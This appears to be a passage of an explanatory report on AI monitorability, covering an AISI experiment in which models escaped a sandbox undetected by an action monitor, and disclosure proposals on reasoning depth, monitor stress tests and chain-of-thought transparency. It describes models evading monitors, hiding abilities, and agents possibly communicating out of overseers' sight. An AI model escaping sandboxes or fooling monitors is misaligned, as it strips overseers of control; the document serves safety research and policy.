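Another experiment tested whether models could break out of a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The rate for earlier models was below 15%. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it did not name, reached 32%.

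The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos refused to try, which were 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the rate for the public model could be much lower. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

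These results have little to do with recurrence, because hidden reasoning can't weaken a monitor that never reads the reasoning, unless hidden planning makes the model's actions more skilful. They matter for the Astra dispute because OpenAI's reassurance relies partly on monitors that watch actions as well as text. Those monitors still work, but the actions are becoming harder to judge too. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

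### Proposals for disclosure

For several days in September, outsiders argued about Astra's design on the basis of one anonymous source and one sentence from OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published on 10 September, calls for regular disclosure instead. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. The rule would cover research prototypes because a company can drop an unmonitorable design more easily before it comes to depend on it.

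Outside evaluators would check the figures without needing to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to the evaluators. Redwood Research also suggests expressing each depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public, with both calculated in the same way. If Pachocki had compared Astra with such a model, anyone could have estimated Astra's depth.

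Measuring depth alone would miss some risks. For instance, agents could share parts of their stored keys and values, which might let them communicate out of sight while adding little depth. Redwood Research therefore proposes a second measure, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A company would measure how much a new design raises the score, both without written reasoning and overall. If the score without written reasoning rises unusually fast compared with the overall score, the design is probably shifting reasoning out of the text. This comparison is close to the experiment that could settle how much Astra's loops matter.

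Companies would also publish evidence from stress tests about every six months. In the mildest test, testers ask a model to complete a forbidden task without a monitor noticing. In stronger tests, they search for the prompt that best helps the model avoid detection, or train the model to avoid it, partly in case the model has been hiding its ability. Each company would also publish a policy on which designs it considers risky and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

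OpenAI made a commitment of this kind in Astra's system card, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It did not state the limit, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a future model had crossed it.

Other proposals ask developers to publish results without disclosing a model's design. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks for four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps them detect it. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task its models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI already has. This would show whether a new model, looped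 or not, departs from the trend.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the EU's code of practice already expects developers to file the kind of report that Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, recommended in 2025. The filing goes to the AI Office, the EU body responsible for general-purpose models, and could let a regulator question a developer about its design in confidence. It would be less useful to outside researchers, or to rival companies trying to judge whether OpenAI is holding back, unless the AI Office published the contents.

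### Was written reasoning ever a lasting safeguard?

Some of this evidence suggests that monitoring written reasoning was bound to become less effective, whatever OpenAI did. If better text prediction alone lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, every developer that improves its pretraining weakens this safeguard, and a ban on looping would only slow the decline.

The safeguard was also always narrower than people sometimes implied in the debate. Pachocki explains that by not training on the reasoning, OpenAI hoped to expose whatever a model gained from reasoning in writing. The method was never meant to reveal harmful tendencies that a model could act on without reasoning in writing, and the range of such actions grows with each generation of models.

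However, a temporary safeguard can still be worth protecting. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could reconstruct what happened because the agents still reasoned in text. Looping could also shorten how long this safeguard lasts. Pretraining improves gradually, whereas a developer that already has a working looped model could try to double the depth in its next model. This is why Greenblatt and Kahn's other experts worried more about what would follow Astra than about Astra itself.

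Results from Anwar and colleagues suggest that training may also undo part of the decline, though they did not test looped models or any model as capable as Astra. Pachocki hopes to combine monitors that read text with monitors that have direct access to the network's hidden states, and OpenAI is working on both kinds. He also wants governments or independent auditors to enforce minimum safety standards, and expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast developers can responsibly go.
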